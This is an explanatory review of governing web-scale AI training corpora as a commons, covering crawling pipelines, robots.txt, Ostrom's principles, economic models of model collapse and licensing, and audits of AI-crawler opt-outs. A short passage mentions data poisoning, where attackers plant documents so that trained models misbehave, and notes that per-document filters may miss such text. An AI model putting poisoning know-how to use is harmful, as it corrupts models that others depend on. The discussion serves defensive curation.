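# Governing web-scale AI training data as a shared commons

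## What a training corpus is and what it means to govern one as a commons

A training corpus is the text, code or images from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the corpus is mostly text. Developers train the model by having it predict the next token in a passage (a token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word) and adjusting the model's internal numbers when the prediction is off. Current models train on trillions of tokens. No single publisher owns that much writing, so developers take most of it from the open web, which contains billions of pages that people wrote for other purposes.

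Many of those people now object or want payment. One proposal is to treat the corpus as a commons, a resource that a defined community governs under rules it helps to make, as some fishing villages govern a fishery. Whether that idea fits depends a good deal on how a corpus is made.

### From web page to training data

A training corpus starts with a crawler, a program that automatically copies web pages and follows their links to more pages. Some companies run their own crawlers, while others start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes its copies for anyone to download. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered in two weeks. The compressed raw captures take up about 85 tebibytes (a tebibyte is slightly more than a terabyte), and the text alone takes up less than 6 tebibytes.

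*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for each step in turning web crawls into training data. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives running to the end of 2024. Software stripped out menus and markup to leave the text. Filters then removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long documents, documents full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents.

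The next step was to remove duplicates, which are extremely common on the web, partly because crawlers return to the same page year after year. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed boilerplate repeated across otherwise different documents.

The last step before training was mixing. A classifier sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, making 480 bins. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different blends and tested them. They then fitted a regression to predict test scores from the blend, and searched for the blend with the best predicted score. Within each topic, they drew more heavily on the higher grades. Adding academic papers, code and mathematics gave a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens,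 from which the team drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion, 76% of it web pages. The mix included text from about 3.15 billion web documents, or one in eighty of those at the start. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the tokens.

These steps involve a lot of judgement. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-trillion-token English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan. Out of 39.1 billion documents, the customary filtering thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion, while the team's own kept 34.2 billion. Part of the difference came from a rule against pages with too few letters, which removes mathematics as well as garbled text. Small models trained on the corpus scored 1.8 points higher on average, over ten benchmarks, than models trained on the best rival public corpus, though that comparison tests the whole pipeline and not the looser thresholds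 alone. Whoever sets such a threshold decides whose writing is included, and at present that is usually an engineer working for the developer.

### Robots.txt and the old exchange

A site owner's main say in all this comes at the crawling step, through a file called robots.txt. In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming the website of Martijn Koster, as the workshop paper *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts, and Koster came up with a way for owners to tell crawlers where to go. Search engines adopted it. It ran as an informal convention for more than twenty years and became a proposed internet standard in 2022. A short file might look like this:

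```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Here, ExampleBot should stay off the entire site, and every other crawler should stay out of the drafts folder. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out the standard in full. A crawler fetches the file, looks for the group of lines under its own name, and uses the asterisk group if it finds none. If two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer, more specific path applies. Crawlers may fetch any page that no rule covers, including every page on a site that has no file.

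All of this depends on the good faith of whoever runs the crawler. The operator picks the crawler's name, and nothing in the protocol prevents a false one. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend passwords or similar measures to anyone who needs to keep visitors out. The core standard also lets site owners write rules for particular crawlers and paths but not for particular purposes, a limitation that mattered little in 1994. An owner who welcomes search engines but refuses AI training can say so only if the two jobs are done by crawlers with different names.

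*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes an old bargain in which publishers supplied content and platforms returned acknowledgement and traffic. Owners let crawlers in because a search engine that copied a page also sent readers to it, and blocking the crawler risked losing those readers. A chatbot trained on the same page can answer a question without sending the reader there. Macpherson and Tumadóttir work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for an open internet, so theirs is an advocate's account, and the bargain was never a formal agreement. Still, it explains the present standoff fairly well. The paper describes this standoff as one between "extractive enclosure", in which AI companies lock up data through exclusive deals, and "defensive enclosure", in which owners block, sue and demand licences.

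### What kind of good a corpus is

Economists classify goods by rivalry (whether one person's use leaves less for others) and excludability (whether people can be kept out at a reasonable cost). In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) apply this classification to information. The table gives their examples, followed by counterparts for training data.

| | Hard to exclude people | Easy to exclude people |
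|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves no less for others** | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets. For training data: text on an open page, or a corpus that anyone can download | Toll or club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres. For training data: a news archive under licence to a few AI companies |
| **Use leaves less for others** | Common-pool resources: libraries, irrigation systems. For training data: the capacity of a public web server, or the time of volunteers who keep a site clean | Private goods: personal computers, doughnuts. For training data: the machines that run the filters |

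A thousand developers can train on the same article without using it up. Whether anyone can be kept from using it depends on technology and law, and this can change even if the text stays the same. Hess and Ostrom warned that new technologies make it possible to capture what used to be a free public good.

Much of what a corpus depends on can run short, however. Server capacity was the first scarcity, and it led to robots.txt. Contributors' effort can also run short, since people who write for readers may write less when the readers stop coming. Each page of spam or planted text makes filtering harder for everyone who uses the corpus later, and Hess and Ostrom list pollution among the typical threats to knowledge commons. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but curating, documenting and hosting it, and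 defending its licence, all use up labour and money.

That argument works, but it leaves a different problem to solve. A fishery fails mainly because people take too many fish. Heavy use can overload servers, but a corpus is more likely to fail because too few people contribute to it or because nobody pays to clean the data. Rules that limit use will not fix those problems by themselves.

### A commons has rules

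The best-known argument against shared resources is biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which imagines a pasture open to all herders. Suppose there are *n* herders, and an extra animal is worth *b* to its owner but does *c* worth of damage to the grazing, shared equally by all of them. The owner gains by adding the animal whenever *b* > *c*/*n*, but the group loses whenever *b* < *c*. With 100 herders, an owner will add an animal worth 1 even if it does 50 worth of damage, because the owner bears only 0.5 of that. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

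Hess and Ostrom's main objection is that Hardin's pasture is open access, a resource anyone may use without rules, rather than a commons. (In scholarly publishing, "open access" means free to read, which they regard as a good thing.) They also criticize Hardin for assuming that the herders hardly talk to each other and care only about immediate gain, and for offering only two remedies, private ownership or government control. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, spent decades collecting cases of irrigators, fishers and forest users who talked to each other, made rules and sustained the resource.

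The web as AI developers find it matches neither picture well. It has rules, but each owner writes them alone, in a robots.txt file or licence, and the users of the corpus have no part in them. If enough owners refuse, the danger is an anticommons, where a resource goes underused because too many people can each say no. This is the opposite of the overuse Hardin described. The legal scholar Michael Heller developed the idea of the anticommons in 1998, and Hess and Ostrom describe how lawyers worried about excessive patenting in biomedical research have used it.

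Ostrom first looked for particular rules that the successful systems shared and found none clearly linked to success. The long-lasting systems did tend to share eight more general features, which she called design principles.

| Design principle | Counterpart for a training corpus |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | It is clear which documents are in the corpus and who may use or change it |
| Rules that fit local needs and conditions | Terms differ for a newspaper, a code repository and a hobby forum, and heavy users contribute more |
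| Those under the rules can help change them | Writers, site owners and developers have a vote on crawling and filtering policy |
| Outside authorities respect the community's right to make rules | Courts and legislators recognise its licences, trusts and contracts |
| Monitoring by or on behalf of members | Members can check who crawls what, and where each document came from |
| Graduated sanctions | A crawler that breaks the rules gets a warning, then slower access, then none |
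| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | A writer can contest inclusion, or a bad filter, without a lawsuit |
| Nested layers of organisation | A wiki or forum keeps its own rules inside a larger body that runs the corpus |

Some of these principles carry over to a training corpus more easily than others. A steward (the organisation that holds and answers for the resource) can sanction a developer by withholding new material, although the developer can keep using what it has already downloaded. There is a lot of new material to withhold, since about a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August archive came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Collective choice is harder, because the same archive covers 33.1 million registered domains, which have too many owners to meet in person. Hess and Ostrom called the principles a place to start an investigation, not a prescription. They noted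 that the principles came from small, homogeneous systems, and left it to further research whether they apply to anything as large as the knowledge commons. Later researchers have tested them in many more natural-resource cases, but that does not settle whether they apply to a corpus.

Hess and Ostrom extended this kind of analysis to information. Standard economics treated knowledge as the classic pure public good, which seemed to leave a community nothing to govern. The Governing Knowledge Commons programme, a series of case studies led by legal scholars, took the idea further. It uses "commons" to mean a way of governing a resource, not the resource itself. Garrido-Merchán picks out two of the programme's observations. People construct the boundaries of a knowledge commons, whereas a lake has a natural shore, and the sharing arrangement often produces the resource it governs. The second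 observation is certainly true of a training corpus, because people have to clean and deduplicate web text to produce something like a 5.93-trillion-token dataset.

Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison's *Governing Knowledge Commons* reports that free riding, the problem everyone expects, was rarely the only one in its case studies, and closer analysis tended to find several. A corpus steward who charged every user might stop the free riding but still lose the volunteers.

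### Three kinds of safety-relevant data

Curators of a corpus for training safe models need to consider safety-relevant data as well as volume and quality. This is data whose presence, absence or corruption changes how dangerous or well-behaved a model is. It includes hazardous knowledge, such as working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, which a curator would want to leave out. It also includes material that shapes a model's conduct, such as stories about how AI systems behave or examples of someone declining a harmful request. Curators also need to protect the corpus against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents so that models trained on them misbehave.

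Each of these goals requires something different of a commons. To leave out hazardous text, somebody has to keep a list of what to remove, and publishing that list for openness would tell people where to look. Robots.txt has the same flaw, since any path in the file becomes public. Choosing text to shape a model's conduct requires agreement on what good conduct is. Preventing tampering is closer to ordinary monitoring, but monitors must watch what goes into the corpus as well as what comes out.

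Some current pipelines have safety filters, but they are fairly blunt. Li and colleagues discard any document whose safety score falls below a threshold, and the pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), another language model, includes a classifier for sensitive content. The safety scores in *CuraWeb* come from a small model trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. So one company's model shaped what counted as unsafe in another company's corpus, and the people who wrote the pages had no part in it. A filter that scores documents one at a time is also poorly suited to catching a planted document, which may read as ordinary.

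The first question is which institutions could keep such a corpus supplied, clean and available to people who did not build it. The second is what evidence there is that these institutions would work with tens of millions of websites and a few very large users, since the design principles for governing a commons come from small groups sharing a river or a forest.

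## Economic models of shared training data

Shared training data can fail because too few people keep writing, because too many owners can refuse to share their data, or because only a few large companies can afford access. Economists have modelled all three problems, and solving one can make another worse.

### When asking is cheaper than finding out

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) gives the simplest account of underproduction, based on a paradox from anthropology that Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying is easier than learning for yourself, so it spreads, but copied knowledge goes out of date when the world changes. Copying keeps spreading until copiers do no better than learners, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

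Le replaces the person being copied with an AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1. Finding it yourself costs *c* and always works, so learners get 1 − *c*. Asking the AI is free and gives the right answer with probability *a*, so askers get *a* on average. When *a* is above 1 − *c*, more people ask. They write down the AI's answers and the next AI trains on them, but some of the facts have changed by then, so accuracy falls. When *a* is below 1 − *c*, people go back to finding answers themselves. If both kinds of people remain, accuracy must settle at *a* = 1 − *c*.

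With *c* = 0.3, the AI's accuracy settles at 0.7. Learners and askers then both get a payoff of 0.7, the same as everyone would have got without the AI. In Le's simulation, the average payoff rises at first, while most people still find things out for themselves, and then falls back. A better-designed AI would not change this, because its long-run accuracy depends only on *c*, the payoff people give up by learning for themselves.

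Some of the training text must also come from people who checked the facts for themselves. If 5% of facts change between one AI and the next, this share must be about 12%. When the AI also publishes text directly, a larger share of people must check facts for themselves, about 18% if the AI writes 30% of the corpus and about 31% if it writes 60%.

The claim that nobody gains depends on everyone having the same costs. Le also tried costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, with the AI writing 30% of the corpus. Accuracy settled at 0.81 and the average payoff at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. The gains went to people with high costs of finding things out. About a third of people, those with the lowest costs, kept doing the work and gained nothing from the AI, which seems to describe many volunteer contributors.

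Low-cost checking helps even more. If people ask the AI, check its answer at a cost of 0.05, and find out for themselves only when it is wrong, accuracy and average payoff both settle at about 0.93, with costs again equal at 0.3. This works whenever checking costs less than *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.21 here. A corpus steward could therefore gain more by keeping a link from each claim to its source than by collecting more text.

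Le has not tested this part of the theory on real users or trained AIs. It also treats people's writing as the only source of fresh information, although an AI also gets some by running code or checking a proof.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a bleaker result. In their model, effort teaches people about their own situation and also adds a little to general knowledge that everyone can use. AI advice about a person's own situation replaces that effort, so general knowledge declines. People need general knowledge to make sense of what they learn, so its decline makes effort less rewarding and they cut back further. Unlike the learners in Le's model, they may not return when the AI gets worse. General knowledge falls to zero if effort responds strongly enough to AI and the advice is accurate enough, but it stays above zero if the AI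 can generate some useful data of its own.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, while more accurate AI advice helps only up to a point. This is about as direct a case for a knowledge commons as economic theory offers. Their other remedy is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose, but it is hard to imagine any developer or government doing that.

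The model assumes that people are identical and that each generation chooses its effort once and then disappears. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real generations overlap, and that including the older generation would change the stability results. People also vary in how much they enjoy contributing. Online communities tend to have a small group who would keep writing regardless of what the AI does, and such a group could keep general knowledge above zero.

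### When AI trains on AI

AI-written text also causes model collapse, in which AIs that train on the output of earlier AIs lose knowledge over the generations, starting with rare knowledge. Le showed this with simple word-prediction programs that started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training on their own output, they had lost four in five of the book's rarer words. Mixing in 30% fresh text preserved three quarters of them, and keeping all the earlier text preserved every one.

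So an archive preserves the data it already holds but cannot supply facts that have changed since. Le also trained a small language model on facts about 2,000 fictional people, some of whom moved city between generations. When 40% moved each time and 30% of the text was fresh, a model that carried its learning forward named an outdated city for 21% of them. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3%. The language model had 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and real facts are more complicated than which city someone lives in.

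Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, work out when model collapse makes AI a net loss. In their model, people work in pairs, and each can do the work, hand it to an AI or do nothing. In their example, human work costs 2 and AI work costs 1.5. When both partners do human work, each gets a benefit of 4.5, half of it from the partner's contribution. AI work starts out just as good but gets worse as more people use AI.

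Without AI, everyone works and gets a benefit of 4.5 minus 2 in effort, or 2.5. If quality drops by 0.4 when everyone uses AI, everyone switches and gets 4.5 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 2.6. If quality would drop by 2 when everyone uses AI, half the people switch and the average payoff falls to 2.25. Each AI user then saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 from the poorer work, so they have no reason to switch back. Their partner also loses 0.5. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI lowers welfare whenever people end up in this kind of mix of human and AI work. AI never lowers welfare for tasks that nobody would do without it.

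People in Le's model end up as well off as they started, while those in Baumann's end up worse off, mainly because an AI user in Baumann's model harms a partner directly. The results depend mostly on two assumptions: that AI output is never better than human output, and that its quality falls as use rises. The first already fails for some tasks. For the second, Baumann and colleagues assume a linear decline for simplicity and report that the results hold for other shapes, but whether quality falls at all depends on what developers keep, filter and check. Le's archive result suggests that developers have some control over it.

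### Paying for human text

An obvious response is to pay people for writing that an AI did not produce. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) gives a formula for the best subsidy: *D*/(2*κ*), where *D* measures how far AI output has drifted from human writing and *κ* is the social cost of each unit of drift. With a drift of 0.34 and the paper's value of 0.85 for *κ*, the subsidy is 0.2. If drift became twice as costly, the subsidy would halve to 0.1. That looks backwards, since a payment to prevent damage should normally rise with the damage. The derivation is too brief to explain this result, so the formula is not a sound basis for setting a subsidy rate.

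The paper's other main result is more useful, although its proof is also only a sketch. When only the sellers know whether a human wrote their text, a scheme that relies on information from them cannot always reach the best outcome, because people selling AI text will say a human wrote it. A subsidy therefore needs an independent record of where each text came from and who or what made it.

Strong copyright might make subsidies unnecessary by letting writers charge developers. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue that strong copyright would still leave writers underpaid if the buyer is powerful enough. Suppose a writer's work resembles nobody else's, each unit of effort *h* adds 1 to the value of the AI, and total effort costs the writer *kh*²/2. The best level of effort for society is *h* = 1/*k*. A single buyer has to offer *kh* per unit to get effort *h*,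 or *kh*² in total, so its profit is *h* − *kh*². That profit is highest at *h* = 1/(2*k*), half the best level for society.

Writers whose work overlaps lose less than original writers do. In a large crowd of similar writers, effort falls to about 79% of the best level, partly because extra effort from each of them would add little value to society. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". The term means that the market falls further short of what original writers' work is worth, not that they get a lower price per unit.

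This can reinforce itself over time. As the AI improves, ordinary writers use it more and their text becomes more alike. The price falls, original writers leave, and the AI cannot improve beyond a certain point, however much of the remaining text its developer buys. But this depends on the developer paying the same price for all text. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original writers would not leave if the developer could recognise and reward them. The real market also has several large buyers, which should weaken the effect. As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all the writers together, and they assume that it knows everything it needs to and has no interests of its own.

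### When every owner can refuse

Giving every writer a strong right to refuse creates the opposite danger, underuse. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) used the empty storefronts of post-Soviet Moscow as his standard example. So many parties had the right to exclude others that the shops went unused. Heller remarked that nobody had built a formal model of the problem, and Buchanan and Yoon (2000) built one in *Symmetric Tragedies*.

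In a standard model, a training project needs licences from *n* owners, all of whom must agree. The share of possible projects that go ahead is *Q* = 1 − *P*, where *P* is the total price of the licences. Supplying another copy costs the owners nothing. An owner who charges *p* while the others charge *R* in total earns *p*(1 − *p* − *R*), which is highest at *p* = (1 − *R*)/2. If all owners charge the same, then *R* = (*n* − 1)*p*, so *p* = 1/(*n* + 1). The total price is then *n*/(*n* + 1), and the share of projects that go ahead falls to 1/(*n* + 1).

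| Separate licensors | Price each charges | Total price | Use | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint licence) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each of the nine owners charges only 0.10, but together they charge 0.90. An owner who raises its price keeps all of the increase, while the other eight share the loss from projects that no longer go ahead. One joint licence would raise use from 0.1 to 0.5 and revenue from 0.09 to 0.25. If the nine split the money equally, each would get about 0.028 instead of 0.01. Developers would pay less per project, owners would earn more, and more projects would go ahead, which is unusual when sellers merge.

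The example assumes that negotiating is free. Two recent papers on AI copyright, *Position* (2026) and *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026), use "anticommons" mainly for the cost of reaching many rights holders. At a hypothetical ten dollars per deal, reaching the owners of the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August archive would cost 331 million dollars before anyone received a royalty. Standard contracts and software could lower that cost, but they would not solve the separate problem of nine essential owners overcharging.

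*The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, an essay in the anthology *The Wealth of the Commons*, notes that close-knit owners can sometimes organise to overcome the pricing problem. Website owners are mostly strangers to each other, so this is less likely to work for them than for, say, a dozen scientific publishers.

### When one source can replace another

The assumption that a project needs every licence is wrong for most web text. Suppose the developer still needs nine sources but ten equally good ones exist, so no owner has a veto. If all ten charge something, the owner left out can get in by charging slightly less. This undercutting continues until the total price is zero, compared with 0.9 when only nine sources exist.

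Every project then goes ahead, but the writers earn nothing, which brings back the underproduction problem. A joint licence, which cut the total price from 0.9 to 0.5 with nine essential owners, raises it from 0 to 0.5 with ten interchangeable ones and halves use. The licence may still be worth having if the money keeps people writing, but its supporters should not promise that it will also make training cheaper.

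The power of individual data owners probably varies by subject. Much of the web is repetitive, as the Olmo 3 team found when removing duplicates, and thousands of pages explain how to boil an egg. But a small town may have only one newspaper, and a language with few speakers may have only one good online archive. The owners of such sources could hold a veto over what an AI learns about their subject, even if withholding their data hardly affects its average test score.

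An owner's veto may also fail in practice. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and a refusal may have little force where the law permits copying without a licence.

### When only large developers can pay

High prices and complicated contracts burden small developers more than large ones. Christian Peukert argues that licensing adds fixed costs, because developers have to negotiate, audit and integrate each deal, and small developers have fewer users to spread those costs across. A licence at 50 million dollars a year costs 5 dollars per user for a company with 10 million users, and 5 cents per user for one with a billion. He expects a similar disadvantage for independent writers, who, unlike large publishers, mostly cannot bargain with AI companies.

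Exclusive licences would make matters worse. The legal scholar Kristelia García describes them as "data moats" around established companies, especially when they cover archives from before about 2022, which contain little AI-generated text. Such archives cannot grow, so a rival that loses access to one cannot commission a replacement.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti made the general argument against this kind of exclusivity in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Because data is nonrival, meaning that many companies can use it at once, society loses when one company keeps it from the others. A company may still hoard data for fear that a rival would use it to displace the company. Jones and Tonetti found that giving consumers the rights to their own data could lead to a nearly optimal outcome, since consumers can sell the same data to many companies while weighing their privacy.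 They were mostly concerned with data that people generate as a by-product of other activities. News investigations are produced deliberately, and sharing them widely does not fund new ones.

The opposing view is that data is an ordinary business cost. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that new companies can raise capital, use open datasets or buy data in a competitive market, and that data owners have good reason to sell to large and small developers alike. It also argues that well-chosen data matters more than volume. By its count, 16 laboratories, several of them start-ups, had produced AIs that beat OpenAI's GPT-4 by November 2024.

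This is good evidence that new companies could enter the market at that time. But most of the entrants could collect much of their text from an open web, so their success is weak evidence of what will happen once the best sources charge for access. Some also had large backers, as Anthropic did with Amazon. The Mercatus Center treats these partnerships as a sign of healthy competition, but they are equally consistent with small companies needing a rich backer.

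How much a buyer values exclusivity also affects whether owners want to sell to everyone. Suppose a leading developer would earn 10 if it alone had an archive, but it and a rival would earn 4 each if both had it. The leader will pay up to 6 more to keep the archive exclusive, while the rival can offer at most 4, so the owner does better with the exclusive deal even though a second copy would cost nothing. If the rival could use a similar archive instead, the leader would gain nothing from exclusivity and the owner might as well sell to both. The foreclosure argument is therefore strongest for irreplaceable sources, which are also the ones that cause problems in the anticommons model.

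### When a licence is worth imposing

Peukert would give all developers a licence to train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. García would intervene only after an exclusive deal, allowing about six months of exclusivity before the archive opened to everyone at a set rate.

A narrower test in legal scholarship requires that the material have demonstrable value for training, that its producer have good reason to withdraw it if unpaid, and that voluntary bargaining fail. Universities, government agencies and large newspapers with several sources of income mostly do not meet the second condition, because they would keep publishing without payment. A specialist news site that depends on advertising may meet all three. It could then accept a standard, non-exclusive licence at a set price, or refuse it and negotiate its own terms.

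The argument for leaving stable publishers out is that if every site could claim payment for restricted material, some open sites would restrict access to collect it. But it is hard to tell which sites would really leave. A site that wants the money has an incentive to look fragile, and a regulator who waits for proof may find that the site has already closed. The test also needs a reasonable price, and where nobody can estimate one, imposing a licence could do more harm than good.

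### What the models leave to measurement

Most of these disagreements depend on quantities that theory cannot determine. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, whether the result is a modest loss or total collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring this response by comparing occupations that adopted AI assistants at different times. Falling activity on question-and-answer sites is initial evidence, but some of the missing questions may be ones that had already been answered.

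To test whether other sources can replace a given one, researchers have to train an AI model without it and see what the model gets wrong, including on narrow subjects where an overall score would hide the errors. The results would show which owners hold a veto, and so whether a joint licence would lower or raise prices. To judge the effect on supply, researchers would also need to know whether payment keeps people writing or mostly goes to those who would have written anyway.

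None of the models includes contributors making rules together or attackers adding harmful text, though both matter for a safe corpus. Contributors respond to a price, or a planner or perfectly informed intermediary decides for them, so the models cannot show whether self-government would do better. Text differs only in how accurate, original or human it is, so a subsidy for human writing would reward a poisoned document that an attacker wrote by hand like any other human text.

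## Audits of how much of the web is closed to AI crawlers, and of who licenses it

An anticommons is a practical danger only if many owners refuse access, and "data moats" matter most if licences are exclusive. Researchers have tried to count both refusals and exclusive licences. Published figures for refusal range from under 1% of websites to 40%, mostly because they counted different things.

### The 2024 baseline

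Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) ran the first large audit, *Consent in Crisis*. They took the 2,000 websites that supplied the most tokens to each of three public training corpora built from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), which gave them about 3,950 different sites. They added 10,000 sites picked at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora. They then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

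A token counted as restricted if the owner of its site told at least one crawler, from a list of those run by AI developers and archives, to stay off the entire site. About 1% of the tokens in the three corpora were restricted in mid-2023, and 5–7% were by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The rise began soon after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that site owners could refuse its training crawler, GPTBot, by name.

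The two 2024 figures differ because large sites close their text to AI crawlers much more often than small ones but supply only a small part of the text. Half of the 2,000 largest sites publish news, compared with 5% of the random sample, and a quarter have a paywall, compared with under 2%. If the largest sites supplied 10% of a corpus and closed off 28% of their text, while all other sites closed off 3%, then 5.5% of the corpus would be closed.

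Both figures estimate how much text a crawler that follows the rules would lose if it returned to the same sites. C4 still contains the restricted pages, because it was built from an April 2019 crawl. The loss depends on whose crawler it is. Among C4's largest sites, those holding 25.9% of the tokens refused OpenAI's crawler, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 4.1% for Meta's. A developer would lose the full 20–33% only if it treated a refusal of any one crawler as a refusal of all of them.

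### Why terms of service disagree with robots.txt

Restrictive terms of service cover far more text. Longpre and colleagues, who used software to classify the terms, estimate that they cover 45–55% of tokens. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 83% for RefinedWeb.

A site's terms of service and its robots.txt disagree partly because the terms can forbid only commercial use, or only use in a competing product, and the core robots.txt standard has no way to make that distinction. Site owners also sometimes name the wrong crawlers. On 4.5% of sites, Longpre and colleagues found rules against "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its crawlers, but no rule against ClaudeBot, which it does recognise.

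The 45% figure is also weak evidence that website owners object to AI training, because many of these terms forbid crawling in general. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, searched the terms pages of ordinary European websites for a specific refusal of AI training or text mining. He estimates that the share of sites with such a refusal ranges from 0.005% in Slovakia to 0.092% in Poland. He counts sites rather than tokens, and most of his sites are small, but much of the gap between his estimates and the 45% figure must come from his narrower question.

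### The counts since then

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) read the robots.txt files of the million websites that Chrome users visit most for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. Lawenda covered 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, sampled software and finance start-ups for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a running count of publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, reports the highest figure in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*.

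All of these audits rely on files that site owners publish. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested how sites respond to actual visits by requesting the same pages as an ordinary Chrome browser and again with only the visitor's declared name changed to that of an AI crawler or assistant.

| Audit | Sample | What counts as closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
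| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | Tokens in three whole corpora | Site fully refuses at least one listed crawler | 5–7% |
| Same | Tokens from the largest sites | Same | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, August–September 2025 | Million most visited sites | Site fully refuses GPTBot | 10.6% (top thousand: 25.2%) |
| Zyte, September 2026, scraping firm's own figures | 11,100 popular sites | Names an AI crawler in a refusal | 12.7% |
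| Same | Same | As above, or refuses all crawlers | 39.9% |
| Mehri and colleagues, October 2026 | 569 start-ups | Refuses a training crawler on at least one of six common pages | 3.2% |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Any AI opt-out in the site's files or page tags | 0.70–3.82%, by country |
| IPTC, November 2026 | 504 publishers | Refuses GPTBot at the top level of the site | 38.1% |
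| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 10,000 most popular sites | Server turns away a visitor using an AI name | 18–28%, by name |

The choice of sample explains most of the spread in these estimates. In Lawenda's five countries, sites on a standard popularity list opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites. A newspaper has text to sell, while a start-up wants crawlers to read its marketing. The 38.1% and 3.2% figures can both be right for their samples, but neither applies to the web as a whole.

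How an audit defines blocking matters almost as much. Zyte's figure triples when it includes sites that block all crawlers, a rule that may be ten years old and unrelated to AI. Other audits find that such blanket blocks are much rarer. Including them raised Lawenda's range only to 1.19–4.03%, and only 4.0% of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sites block Google's search crawler. Some sites block all crawlers except Google's, but that would have to be very common to explain the difference. The 40% headline figure is best treated as an outlier.

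Counting the sites that name a crawler in their rules can also overstate how many block it. Of the 569 start-ups that Mehri and colleagues examined, 98 had a rule naming GPTBot, but only 11 refused it on any page tested.

Many audits take their list of sites from Common Crawl, which can make them underestimate how many sites opt out, because its crawler obeys robots.txt and so rarely records sites that refuse it. Lawenda checked this with 10,000 addresses drawn at random from the Slovak national registry. Of the reachable sites, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the Common Crawl list understated the rate by about a third.

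### Who is doing the refusing

Many of these refusals come from a web platform's default settings rather than a decision by the site's owner. Czech and Slovak shops often run on a platform called Shoptet, which writes their robots.txt for them. In August or September 2026, Shoptet appears to have added a default line refusing AI training, which shop owners can change. Lawenda attributes 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones to that template. Without it, the Czech rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%, so one company's setting more than quadrupled a national refusal rate within weeks. On platforms that switch the opt-out on by default, 60–95% of sites carry it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on themselves.

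The steward of a shared corpus could negotiate with a few dozen platforms instead of tens of millions of domain owners, which would remove much of the work of bargaining. But the platforms would be negotiating on behalf of people who may never have seen the setting.

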